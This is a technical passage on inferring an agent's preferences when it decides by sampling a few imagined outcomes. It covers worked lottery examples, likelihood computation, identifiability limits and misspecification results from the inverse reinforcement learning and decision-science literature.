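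The sampling explanation is that Alice rarely imagines winning. With ten representative samples, a single imagined win is enough to make her buy whenever the prize is worth more than 10, so the likelihood is the same for a prize of 27, 200 or a million. From her ticket choices alone, an analyst cannot tell whether she doesn't want the prize or rarely imagines winning it. The analyst's assumption about the sampling rule matters as much as the data. If Alice used utility-weighted sampling with ten samples, she would almost certainly imagine winning a prize of 200 often enough to buy more than once, so her record would again suggest that she places a low value on the prize.

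The second bet separates the explanations because a sampling agent will rarely miss an outcome with a probability of one half. All ten samples miss it only once in 1,024 decisions, so whether Alice accepts depends on how much she values the prize. If it is worth 200 to her, each simulated win adds 20 to the average, so she needs three wins to cover the price of 50. She gets at least three 95% of the time. If the prize is worth 27 to her, even ten wins can't cover the price.

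A small example shows how the two bets together inform the joint posterior. We assume that sampling is representative, the prize is worth 27 or 200, and the sample count is 1, 10 or 100, with all six combinations equally likely at first.

| Value of the prize | n | Before any choices | After one purchase in ten offers | After Alice also accepts the second bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | 17% | 8% | 0% |
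| 27 | 10 | 17% | 35% | 0% |
| 27 | 100 | 17% | 14% | 0% |
| 200 | 1 | 17% | 8% | 11% |
| 200 | 10 | 17% | 35% | 89% |
| 200 | 100 | 17% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The analyst learns mainly about n from Alice's choice about the ticket. The probability of ten samples rises from 33% to 70%, while the probability that the prize is worth 200 falls only from 50% to 43%. This fall comes from the possibility that Alice draws 100 samples, enough for the size of the prize to affect her choice. Alice then accepts the second bet, which rules out the low value. If she had refused it, the probability of the high value would have dropped to about 10%.

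A posterior of exactly zero is too confident, because Alice might have pressed the wrong button. Analysts usually allow for such mistakes by including a lapse rate, a small probability that the agent ignores its estimates and chooses at random. With a lapse rate of 2%, the same choices imply a 98% probability that the prize is worth 200, instead of 100%.

With so few choices, n remains uncertain even if the analyst knows the prize is worth 200. If every value of n from 1 to 100 is equally likely at first, one purchase in ten offers makes 10 and 11 the most probable values, but 91% of the posterior probability is spread between 4 and 50. A hundred purchases in a thousand offers would narrow the range to roughly 9 to 12.

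The value of the prize is also hard to pin down with a single kind of bet. At a price of 50 and with ten samples, an agent needs three simulated wins whether the prize is worth 170 or 240, so its choices are equally likely in both cases. The likelihood changes only at values where a different number of wins becomes necessary:

| Value of the prize | Simulated wins needed | Chance of accepting at a price of 50 |
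|---|---|---|
| 100 to 125 | 5 | 62% |
| 125 to 167 | 4 | 83% |
| 167 to 250 | 3 | 95% |
| 250 to 500 | 2 | 99% |

Offering the bet at several prices puts these steps in different places and narrows the range. The steps also cause trouble for fitting software that follows the slope of the likelihood, because the slope is zero almost everywhere. A grid of candidate values avoids the problem, as does any search method that compares likelihoods without using slopes.

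### Three ways to compute the likelihood

The analyst can calculate each choice probability exactly, approximate it with a normal curve, or estimate it by simulating the agent. The comparison below applies all three methods to an agent that draws ten samples of one uncertain option.

| Method | Work for one choice probability | Error | Result for the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 11 terms if the option has two outcomes, 1,001 if it has five, 92,378 if it has ten | Rounding only | 9.6% |
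| Normal approximation | One formula | Large when rare outcomes matter | 56% |
| Simulation with 10,000 runs | 100,000 simulated outcomes | About 0.3 percentage points | Usually 9.3% to 9.9% |

**Exact enumeration** works through every possible tally of outcomes, since the order of the samples doesn't affect the average. It is the natural choice for simple gambles, because n samples of a gamble with two outcomes have only n + 1 possible tallies. Covering 100 candidate prize values, every sample count up to 100 and two kinds of bet takes about a million tallies, which an ordinary computer handles quickly. When both options are uncertain and the agent samples them independently, the analyst can sort each option's possible averages and go through the two lists together, instead of comparing every tally of one with every tally of the other.

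**The normal approximation** needs only the mean and variance of each option, so computing it takes no longer for a thousand samples than for one. For the second bet it gives 94.3%, close to the exact 94.5%. But for the ticket it gives Alice's record a likelihood of about 0.003, when the exact figure is 0.387. If an analyst knew that n was 10 but used the approximation, the best-fitting value for the prize would be about 20, a tenth of its real value to her. Checking a few cases exactly is worthwhile before using the approximation for a whole data set.

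**Simulation** can handle any agent that the analyst can program, including one that plans several steps ahead. It is least reliable for rare choices. If an agent makes a certain choice once in 10,000 decisions on average, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 simulated decisions won't include it, and the estimated likelihood will then be zero. A lapse rate prevents this too. Simulation also makes a model look slightly worse than it is, because random errors in the estimated probabilities lower their average logarithm. If the analyst runs M separate simulations for each choice, the correct model loses about 1/(2M) units of log-likelihood per choice. With 100 runs per choice and 1,000 choices, it loses about 5 units, which lowers its likelihood by a factor of about 150 relative to a model that the analyst can calculate exactly.

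An analyst can consider many possible sample counts without running a separate simulation for each. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) point out in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that this holds for any anytime algorithm, which improves its answer step by step and can stop at any point. A sampling agent works this way because it can update its running average after each sample. An analyst who simulates 100 samples and records which option leads after each one learns what the agent would have chosen at every sample count up to 100. Separate simulations for each count would take 5,050 samples.

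### Agents written as programs

This general way of handling an agent's limitations owes much to Evans and colleagues, who wrote each agent as a short program. One function chooses an action, another calculates its expected utility, and each calls the other to look ahead. The programming language, WebPPL, includes general methods for inferring a program's hidden settings from its output. An analyst can therefore study a different bias by changing the agent's program, without devising a new method of inference.

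In the model used by Evans and colleagues, a candidate agent is defined by its utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise level and type. The type determines whether the agent discounts the future and, if so, whether it foresees its own temptations. They gave each component a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the continuous ones into a grid and enumerated every combination.

Beliefs and utilities have to be inferred together. In one of their examples, Beth takes a long route to the vegetarian café, and a noodle shop in the area happens to be closed. She may have been avoiding the donut shop, acting partly at random, or hoping to get noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. Her route suggests that she values noodles highly if she firmly believed the shop was open, but it reveals nothing about how much she likes them if she knew it was closed. Similarly, Alice's refusal of the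 ticket reveals little about how much she values the prize if she never imagined winning it.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain routes like these, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated explanations based on temptation highest, in line with the model. This result makes the model a plausible account of how observers interpret behaviour, but doesn't show that the inferred preferences are correct, because the travellers were fictional.

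The agents in this work have false beliefs or preferences that are inconsistent over time, but they calculate expected utility exactly and make softmax choices, so they are not sampling agents. In his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, Evans observes that the mere possibility of faulty beliefs or plans makes a person's preferences harder to infer. Possible sampling also makes them harder to infer, because uncertainty about n adds to the uncertainty about the utilities.

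*Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, a paper by Evans and co-authors from the 2015 NIPS Workshop on Bounded Optimality, introduced Monte Carlo agents, which plan approximately by simulation, to this line of research. According to the Future of Life Institute, which funded the project, the paper handled these agents and two kinds of short-sighted agent in a single concise model. The institute's summary also reports that algorithms which assume optimal behaviour draw mistaken conclusions in simple everyday scenarios, and that these mistakes "can get arbitrarily bad".

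In the ticket example, an analyst who assumes perfect maximisation could underestimate the prize's value to the agent by any amount. A perfect maximiser refuses the ticket only if the prize is worth no more than 100 to it, so the analyst will conclude this from any refusal. But an agent with ten representative samples refuses 90.4% of the time even if the prize is worth a million to it.

### Fitting the sample count to risky choices

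*Heuristics in risky decision-making relate to preferential representation of information* (Russek, Moran and colleagues, 2024) gives the full procedure for a sampling agent. On each trial, participants chose between a sure number of points and a gamble with two possible outcomes, one close to zero and the other much larger. Some blocks involved gains and others losses. The probability of either outcome was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and participants learned in advance which picture stood for which probability. In the main experiment, 19 people each made 288 decisions while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from their brain activity.

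Russek and colleagues fitted two sampling models alongside several others. In both, the agent uses importance sampling to estimate how much better the gamble is than the sure points. One model draws outcomes with their true probabilities, while the other uses utility-weighted sampling, with the sure amount as the reference point. The agent draws a new number of samples S for each decision, up to seven, from a bell-shaped distribution over whole numbers. The likelihood is then

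P(accept) = Σ P(S) × Σ P(k of the S samples are outcome 1) × P(accept | k, S),

where the first sum runs over all values of S and the second over all values of k from 0 to S. The last term is 1 if the estimate favours the gamble, 0 if it favours the sure points and one half for a tie. (The printed formula for the estimate counts the samples of the other outcome as 1 − k, which should evidently be S − k.) Each model has three free parameters. One sets the centre of the distribution of sample counts, and the other two determine how quickly utility levels off as gains and losses grow, so the fit infers tastes and sample counts together.

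Russek and colleagues based the study's main results on a simpler model than either sampling model. It adds a score for the odds of the better outcome to a score for the difference in reward. They chose it because it gave a more parsimonious fit to the choices and its parameters were easier to recover from data. They don't claim that people evaluate gambles by adding such scores.

A calculation for one gamble shows why sampling models may be hard to tell apart in a task like this. Suppose utility equals points, and an agent chooses between 40 points for certain and a 60% chance of 75 points, with nothing otherwise.

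| Samples | Chance of gambling, true probabilities | Chance of gambling, utility-weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 57% |
| 2 | 36% | 57% |
| 3 | 65% | 60% |
| Unknown, with 1, 2 and 3 equally likely | 54% | 58% |

The two rules make clearly different predictions if the agent always draws two samples. If the analyst doesn't know the number of samples and averages over the possibilities, the difference shrinks to about four percentage points, and detecting it reliably would take roughly a thousand repetitions of this gamble. The rules would be easier to tell apart in gambles with very unequal odds, but every outcome in the experiment had a probability of at least 20%.

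The brain recordings offered indirect evidence about which outcomes people considered. Russek and colleagues trained software to recognise the brain activity produced by each outcome's picture, then looked for that activity during the first half second after participants saw the odds. Activity for the likelier outcome tended to be greater in people whose choices depended more on probability, as did activity for the larger outcome in people whose choices depended more on reward. A second experiment with 88 people used a reaction-time test instead of the scanner and found the same relationships, though both were weak, with rank correlations of about 0.2 in magnitude.

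These results are correlations, and the first sample was small. If they hold up, people may differ in which outcomes they simulate as well as in how many. An analyst who assumes the same sampling rule for everyone could mistake these differences for differences in preferences. Recordings like these might eventually help prevent that mistake, because they provide evidence separate from the choices the analyst is trying to explain.

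### Inferring other limits

Several projects have used the same statistical approach to infer limits other than sampling. Their results show how well an analyst can recover a hidden limit, but not whether the agents estimate utilities from simulated outcomes.

Jacob and colleagues infer an agent's budget, which is how long it searches before acting. The agent draws a budget for each decision, and the analyst averages over the possible budgets, much as Russek and colleagues average over sample counts. In the first of three tests, simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits, each worth a different reward. The inferred budgets were almost exactly right. The fitted model also predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model, whose fits did not differ significantly between the agents. But the agents followed the model's assumptions,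 so this tested the inference under ideal conditions.

The advantage nearly disappeared with human data. One dataset contained 46,994 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour for another to identify. The budget was the number of times a speaker reasons about how a listener would interpret a word. When players were grouped by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a softmax version. When rounds were grouped by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse than the softmax version, with 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess, the budget was the size of a tree search. When players were grouped by rating, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a model that varied how much the search explores and 42.1% for a network that imitated human moves without searching.

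The inferred budgets were more informative than these scores suggest. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available for each move, as a measure of thinking should. However, the chess model estimated the values of positions beforehand and fitted only the budgets. It also evaluated positions with a neural network instead of random play, so its budget does not count sampled outcomes. Of the three tests, only the simulated maze involved inferring unknown rewards together with the budget.

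**Memory.** Zhu, Katt and Kaski, in *More Than Irrational* (2026), infer how quickly a user forgets. Their simulated user looks at an object in one room of a maze, then has to walk to whichever of two exits shows the same object. At every step, the user loses each memory of the object with probability θ. The user plans for this forgetting, so a user with θ = 0.4 takes extra looks at the object, and one with θ = 0.7 goes back to check. At θ = 1, looking doesn't help, so the user guesses.

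Here the user's whole sequence of memories is unobserved, and averaging over it exactly quickly becomes impossible. The computation required grows faster than exponentially with the number of steps, because every past observation may or may not have faded at each later step. Zhu and colleagues instead simulate many possible memories for each candidate θ, update them after every step and give more weight to those that make the user's next action likely. This method, called nested particle filtering, reduced the average error in θ by 90% within 45 steps and to about 0.009 after 100. In one run, the posterior at first shifted between 0.4 and 0.6, because users with different memories often act alike.

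An automated assistant that used the inferred θ learned to leave alone users with good memories, to remind moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and to tell the most forgetful users where to go. But the study included no real people, and the analyst knew the user's goal and how the maze worked. The analyst inferred the user's memory and beliefs but took the utilities as given.

**Learning.** An agent may also choose badly at first because it is still learning how its actions work. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume that such an agent's choices improve over time. They prove for several inference methods either that they are guaranteed to work or that no such guarantee is possible. More experience would improve this agent's choices, whereas a sampling agent with a fixed n would keep declining the ticket.

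**Several limits at once.** Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) come closest to inferring a full set of utilities together with the ways an agent falls short of maximising them, in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, play three games against a partner that followed a known rule. In one game players could pay into a common fund, in another they had to contribute enough to avoid the risk of a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out. Each model played 500 versions of each game, 100 of them ten times, both without special instructions and under 24 sets of instructions about what to value.

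The utility function has weights for monetary payoffs, inequality and the environment, plus a parameter that divides the monetary weight between the player and its partner. Five more parameters describe imperfect choice: softmax precision, discounting of later rounds, a tendency to plan only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and a lapse rate. Abels and colleagues fix the scale of utility by making the absolute values of the three main weights add up to 1. They then use a Markov chain to sample likely combinations of all the parameters from the joint posterior without listing every combination.

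Allowing for imperfect choice gave better predictions for games left out of the fit than assuming optimal planning did. The inferred preferences also broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.92, 0.89 and 0.87 between intended and estimated weights in the three games. But the average estimate barely differed between instructions that called for a monetary weight of one third (0.47) and those that called for one half (0.48). For models told to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight averaged 0.99 in the game with the shared loss but only 0.42 in the game with the shared resource.

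Without special instructions, all three models gave their own and their partner's payoffs about equal weight in a separate set of one-off choices, but gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff in the games. The models could really be pursuing different goals in the two settings, or their decision-making in games could have some feature that the five parameters do not capture.

Sampling error is one such feature. Abels and colleagues calculate the expected value of every action exactly and use softmax precision to account for all errors in evaluation. In the game with the shared loss, an agent that imagined only a few outcomes might overlook an unlikely loss and contribute too little. Softmax precision does not depend on how likely a loss is, so fitting the model might lead us to attribute the low contributions to a lack of concern for the partner or the environment. Varying the probability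 of the loss while keeping the expected loss constant would help distinguish sampling error from lack of concern, just as the even-chance bet does for the ticket.

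## When the inference goes wrong and how to tell

A sampling model can fit Alice's choices perfectly even if she doesn't sample. Other explanations predict the same choices, and some of them imply different preferences.

### Explanations that look like sampling

Suppose the ticket costs $1 and pays $200, and Alice buys it about once in ten offers. An agent that values each dollar at one unit of utility and draws ten samples would do the same. So would three other agents, all of which make softmax choices with a constant of 3:

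- **Curved utility.** Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the utility of an amount of money is that amount to the power of 0.62. The prize is worth only 27, which makes the ticket worth −0.73.
- **Probability weighting.** The agent values the prize at 200 and knows the odds, but treats a probability of 0.01 as if it were 0.0013. The ticket then seems to be worth 200 × 0.0013 − 1 = −0.74.
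- **False belief.** The agent values the prize at 200 and weighs probabilities correctly, but wrongly believes that the ticket wins only 0.13% of the time.

| Choice | Sampling, n = 10 | Curved utility | Probability weighting | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | 9.6% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Accept the mirror bet | 90.4% | 90.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Pay $50 for an even chance of $200 | 95% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
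| Buy the ticket after hearing the true odds | 9.6% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 95% |
| Buy a $1 ticket with a 1% chance of $1,000 | 9.6% | 30% | 71% | 71% |

The ticket, its mirror and the even-chance bet barely distinguish these agents. The even-chance bet ruled out a low value for the prize in the earlier inference, but there, paying the price reduced utility by 50 units. For the agent with curved utility, paying $50 reduces utility by only 11 units.

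Telling Alice the odds shows whether she had a false belief about them. Raising the prize helps distinguish the remaining explanations, because an agent that draws ten samples buys whenever it simulates a win, however large the prize. If an analyst offers her the $1,000 ticket ten times and attributes four or more purchases to probability weighting and fewer to sampling, the analyst will be wrong only about 1% of the time, whichever of the two is true.

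Changing the probability may not distinguish an agent that samples outcomes from one that weights probabilities. Drazen Prelec's weighting formula, which economists often use, replaces a probability p with exp(−(−ln p)^a). With a = 1.24, it turns 0.01 into 0.0013 and 0.1 into 0.06. An agent that weights probabilities this way buys a $1 ticket with a 10% chance of $20 about 65% of the time, almost exactly as often as an agent that draws ten samples.

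Softmax noise on its own can imitate sampling on the coin bet, but not on the ticket.

### Why choices alone cannot settle the matter

An analyst can test only the rival explanations they think of, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can rule out every rival. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents its utilities, and a planner, which turns those utilities into choices. For any utilities, some planner yields the observed choices, such as one that ignores the utilities and makes those choices regardless.

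The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and they find that absurd explanations are among the simplest. Three of them would fit anything Alice does:

- She wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce her choices.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake.
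- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

Each program needs a description of Alice's behaviour and a few extra lines. A realistic explanation also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how serious they are. Another explanation is almost as simple as the correct one, but gives Alice the opposite preferences and a planner that reverses them. Both explanations predict the same choice in every situation, so further observations can't distinguish them.

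The proof that any utilities fit some planner is trivial and hard to dispute. The results about simplicity assume a programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and they support this with qualitative arguments. For example, people disagree about which choices in the Allais paradox are rational, so a program that labels some of them as mistakes has to include a judgement that isn't contained in the behaviour.

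### What a known sampling procedure adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the preferences that observation alone can't establish. A sampling model is one such assumption: the agent averages the utilities of the outcomes it simulates and picks the option with the highest average. This rules out all three absurd explanations and the twin, which picks the lowest average of reversed utilities. The analyst can then estimate the utilities and the sample count, as far as the available bets allow.

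If the agent is a computer program, the analyst may be able to read the procedure in its code. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who stays in a hand against Bob. In one version of her program, she wants to win his money, and the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is high. In the other, she wants to flatter him by losing, and the code estimates her chance of winning from his behaviour and stays in when it is low. The action is the same in both versions, but the analyst can tell the motives apart from the code, provided that the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents it.

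Nobody can read a person's procedure this way. We might instead infer it from resource rationality, the assumption that people use the best procedure their limits allow. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this approach in principle but expect it to be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

Another approach is to look for signs that people themselves would regard a choice as a mistake. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three such methods in experiments on risky choice. One looks for specific misconceptions, another measures how confident people are, and the third checks whether they behave the same way in a related task where that behaviour is objectively wrong. The methods classified different choices as mistakes, and therefore led to different conclusions about people's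 real attitudes to risk.

### How much a wrong model matters

Several papers from 2021 to 2024 examined how much a wrong choice model distorts the inferred utilities. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that irrational choices sometimes hinder inference and sometimes help it if the analyst knows what form the irrationality takes. Wrongly assuming softmax choice did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to the nearer of two rewards because it can't see the other. An analyst who assumes softmax concludes that the nearer reward can't be much smaller than the other.

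Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, an analyst who wrongly assumes a softmax model still identifies the best option if the agent picks every option sometimes and the best one most often. If the analyst instead assumes perfect maximisation, the agent must actually maximise perfectly. An agent with ten samples violates the softmax condition for the ticket, because it makes the better choice only 9.6% of the time. It satisfies the condition for the coin bet, and would satisfy it for the ticket with 69 or more samples. The softmax guarantee covers only the best option. To recover the whole ranking of possible courses of action, the analyst must be right about everything except the softmax constant.

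The later paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures errors on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true rewards rank all courses of action the same way, to 1, where the rankings are exactly reversed.

| What the analyst gets wrong | Smallest error that the analyst can guarantee |
|---|---|
| The softmax constant, by any amount | 0 |
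| The discount rate, by any amount | No better than 0.5 |
| The probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes, by any amount | No better than 0.5 |
| The observed choice probabilities, by a small amount | No better than 1 |

The last result applies to every model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with the rewards. The clearest example is an agent that is almost indifferent. A softmax agent with a constant of 3 chooses A 50.7% of the time if it prefers A to B by 0.01, and 49.3% of the time if it prefers B by the same amount. A tiny error in the observed rate can therefore reverse the inferred preference, and this reversal counts as the largest possible error even though the preference is very weak.

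These are worst cases over a very wide range of possible rewards, so an analyst who can narrow that range may avoid some of them. A sampling agent's choice probabilities change in jumps, so the result about smooth models doesn't apply to it directly. But when the agent draws ten samples, even an analyst with the right model can't tell from its choices about the ticket whether the prize is worth 50 or 200.

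Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They showed that a tiny bias can cause a huge error if it affects exactly the actions in the data, but they consider such a bias unlikely in practice. They also proved that under certain conditions

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average difference between the true and assumed choice probabilities,

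where the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood of the choices curves as the reward changes, and it must be positive everywhere.

In simulated mazes and a moon-landing game, the inferred reward was more accurate when the assumed model was closer to the true one. This was also true for a model trained on ten people's attempts at the landing game. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' proof assumes a single reward fits the data best, which isn't true of most real data, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often the other conditions hold.

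An analyst can't rely on the bound when inferring the value of the ticket's prize. With ten samples, the likelihood is the same for every prize above 10, so it has no curvature in that range. The softmax model isn't close to the truth either. With a constant of 3 and a prize of 200, it predicts the agent buys the ticket 95% of the time.

### Ranges instead of single answers

Work from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on what remains uncertain even when the model is right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result for softmax agents that plan several steps ahead. If the analyst adds a bonus for reaching a state and subtracts it, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves, the agent's choices stay the same. The analyst therefore cannot distinguish the original rewards from the altered ones, however much data is available.

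Skalse and Abate's papers identify another ambiguity when rewards also depend on chance. Moving reward between an action's outcomes doesn't change a softmax agent's choices if the average stays the same. For example, a softmax agent treats a lottery ticket with an average gain of 1 like a sure gain of 1. An agent with ten samples always takes the sure gain but rarely buys the ticket, so an analyst can learn something about individual outcomes from its choices that they can't learn from a softmax agent's.

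*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that several well-known models of imperfect choice can explain the same data in more than one way, even if the data include choices from every possible menu. In the model of *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), however, comparing choices between two options with choices among three identifies the agent's preferences. Counting how often the agent chooses each option can mislead, because an option it rarely picks from any menu may not be the worst.

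An analyst can also report every answer that fits the observed choices. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on how often people would choose something in a new situation, using every distribution of preferences that matches their past choices. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend maximising performance under the least favourable reward that fits.

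Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to buy Alice a ticket and knows that she draws ten samples. Her ticket choices are consistent with any prize worth more than 10 to her. If the prize is worth only slightly more than that, buying the ticket loses about 0.9 on average, so a cautious assistant doesn't buy it. Now suppose she also accepts the even-chance bet, which requires giving up 50 units of utility, about 95% of the time over many offers. The prize must then be worth between 167 and 250 to her, so buying the ticket gains at least 0.67 on average.

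In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) find that an agent's past behaviour can leave its next choice uncertain even when it maximises expected utility perfectly and its utilities are known. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects its patients' health and blood pressure. It then meets patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit everything observed so far. Under one, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of these patients and treatment 0 in 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 succeeds in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. An observer can't tell which model the system relies on, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

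Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision under a new condition. This is easier if the condition was already common where the agent learned. When a bet has stated odds, the analyst can reasonably assume the agent believes them. But in unfamiliar surroundings, a sampling agent has to simulate outcomes from its own beliefs, which its past choices may not reveal.

### Noise that looks like a preference

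Wilcox warns that the person with greater estimated risk aversion isn't always more likely to choose the safer option, and this effect is easy to reproduce. Economists often give an amount of money x the utility x^(1−r)/(1−r), or ln x if r is 1, where a higher r means greater risk aversion. The table shows how often two agents prefer an even chance of $10 or $1 to a certain $4.

| Risk aversion (r) | Softmax, constant of 10 | Ten representative samples |
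|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly 100% | 83% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 22% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 36% | 0.1% |

As r increases beyond about 2, the formula makes the utilities more similar, so the softmax agent chooses more randomly. An analyst who sees someone take the gamble 22% of the time can't tell whether r is 5 or about 0.78. Apesteguia and Ballester show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that the usual models of attitudes to risk and delay can have this defect, and warn that it may bias estimates or make preferences impossible to identify.

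A sampling agent avoids the problem here because bringing all the utilities closer together doesn't change which average is higher. It takes the gamble if the share of $10 outcomes among its samples exceeds a break-even point, which rises from 33% when r is 0 to 60% when r is 1 and 83% when r is 2. If the number of samples is fixed, greater risk aversion therefore never makes the agent more likely to gamble.

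Noise can also produce the common ratio effect, which many researchers interpret as a violation of expected utility. The students who read the odds in the Technion study showed this effect. In one problem, 64% preferred 3 for certain to an 80% chance of 4. When both probabilities were a quarter as large, only 36% preferred the 25% chance of 3 to the 20% chance of 4. Dividing both probabilities by four divides the gap in expected utility by four, so someone who always maximised expected utility wouldn't switch.

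A smaller gap makes noisy choices more random. If a softmax agent chose the certain 3 in 64% of cases, it would choose the 25% chance of 3 in only 54%. This noise could explain about 10 of the 28 percentage points, although each figure comes from only 25 students.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue that one can infer little about people's preferences from the common ratio effect without strong assumptions about noise. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, they asked 900 people online to value the options instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common ratio preference.

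Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that such valuation tests are themselves biased under standard expected-utility assumptions. Later evidence is also more mixed. A Caltech seminar abstract on follow-up work by McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues reports small but significant common ratio preferences. The resulting paper, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), describes patterns that the leading alternatives to expected utility can't explain. Noise probably accounts for part of the classic effect, but how much is still in dispute.

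### A checking procedure

Before relying on an inference about Alice, an analyst can take five steps.

1. **Recover known utilities.** Simulate sampling agents with known utilities and sample counts, and check that the inference recovers both. Over many simulated data sets, 90% intervals should contain the true values about 90% of the time. Then fit the same model to simulated rivals. In the ticket example, the agent with probability weighting would look like one with ten samples. The analyst would be right that it values the prize at 200, but would predict that it buys the $1,000 ticket 10% of the time instead of 71%.
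2. **Repeat identical choices.** A hundred offers of the ticket determine Alice's purchase rate with a standard error of about three percentage points. The repetitions have to come from one person, because a group in which one member in ten always buys has the same average as a group in which everyone buys one time in ten. It also helps to let people answer that they can't decide. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that forcing a choice between options people can't tell apart produces noisy data.
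3. **Vary the probability, the prize and the spread.** With ten samples, an agent takes a coin bet that gains 3 or loses 1 95% of the time, but one that gains 21 or loses 19 only 62% of the time. A risk-averse person might show the same pattern. The bets on the opposite sides are more informative. The sampling agent accepts a bet that gains 1 or loses 3 only 5% of the time, but one that gains 19 or loses 21 38% of the time. Risk aversion alone gives no reason to find the second bad bet more attractive.
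4. **Vary the time allowed.** More time should increase the sample count without changing the utilities.
5. **Predict new gambles.** The most useful ones are those on which the surviving explanations disagree, such as the $1,000 ticket. The analyst should record the predictions before seeing the choices.

### Separating resources from utilities by changing the time

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, show how to carry out the fourth step. They gave 30 people puzzles in which they had to choose black or white for each of three circles, so that each of six surrounding patterns matched at least one circle in colour and position. Only one of the eight possible answers was correct. After 90 practice trials of 10 seconds, participants completed 285 trials lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing how long each would last.

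In the model that Ortega and Stocker fitted, the probability of answer y to puzzle x is

P(y | x) ∝ P₀(y) × exp(β × U_x(y)),

where P₀ describes the person's habits, U_x is the utility of each answer and β measures the resources available for thinking. They kept the utilities the same at all three durations and let β vary. At any single duration, only the product of β and the utilities matters, so a poor answer could reflect either little time or a weak preference. With several durations, a change in β has to strengthen or weaken every preference in the same proportion, which the data could contradict. The scale is still arbitrary, and Ortega and Stocker fixed it by setting β to 1 for one second.

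The estimated β rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time allowed. With less time, people relied more on habits, such as giving the answer that was most often correct. In all four puzzles that people had practised, the correct answer had the highest estimated utility. The model's average error was 0.0347 bits, compared with 0.0498 for a softmax model without habits. However, Ortega and Stocker measured both errors on the same choices they used for estimation, and they didn't test whether people draw samples.

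The same design could apply to Alice's ticket. In the table, each increase in time is assumed to double either the number of samples or the softmax constant. The table also includes an agent that values the prize at 200 but whose habit alone would lead it to buy only 3.7% of the time.

| Time allowed | Sampling (5, 10 or 20 samples) | Probability weighting (constant of 1.5, 3 or 6) | Habit of declining (constant of 0.5, 1 or 2) |
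|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.9% | 25% | 6.0% |
| Medium | 9.6% | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| Long | 18% | 1.2% | 22% |

With more time, the sampling agent buys more often, while the agent with probability weighting buys less often because it more consistently avoids what it considers a bad bet. This comparison works only if the extra time doesn't change Alice's preferences or method. It might change them, since people in the typing study took more risks after spending two minutes imagining outcomes. Keeping the duration secret, as Ortega and Stocker did, at least prevents her from planning a different approach for longer trials.

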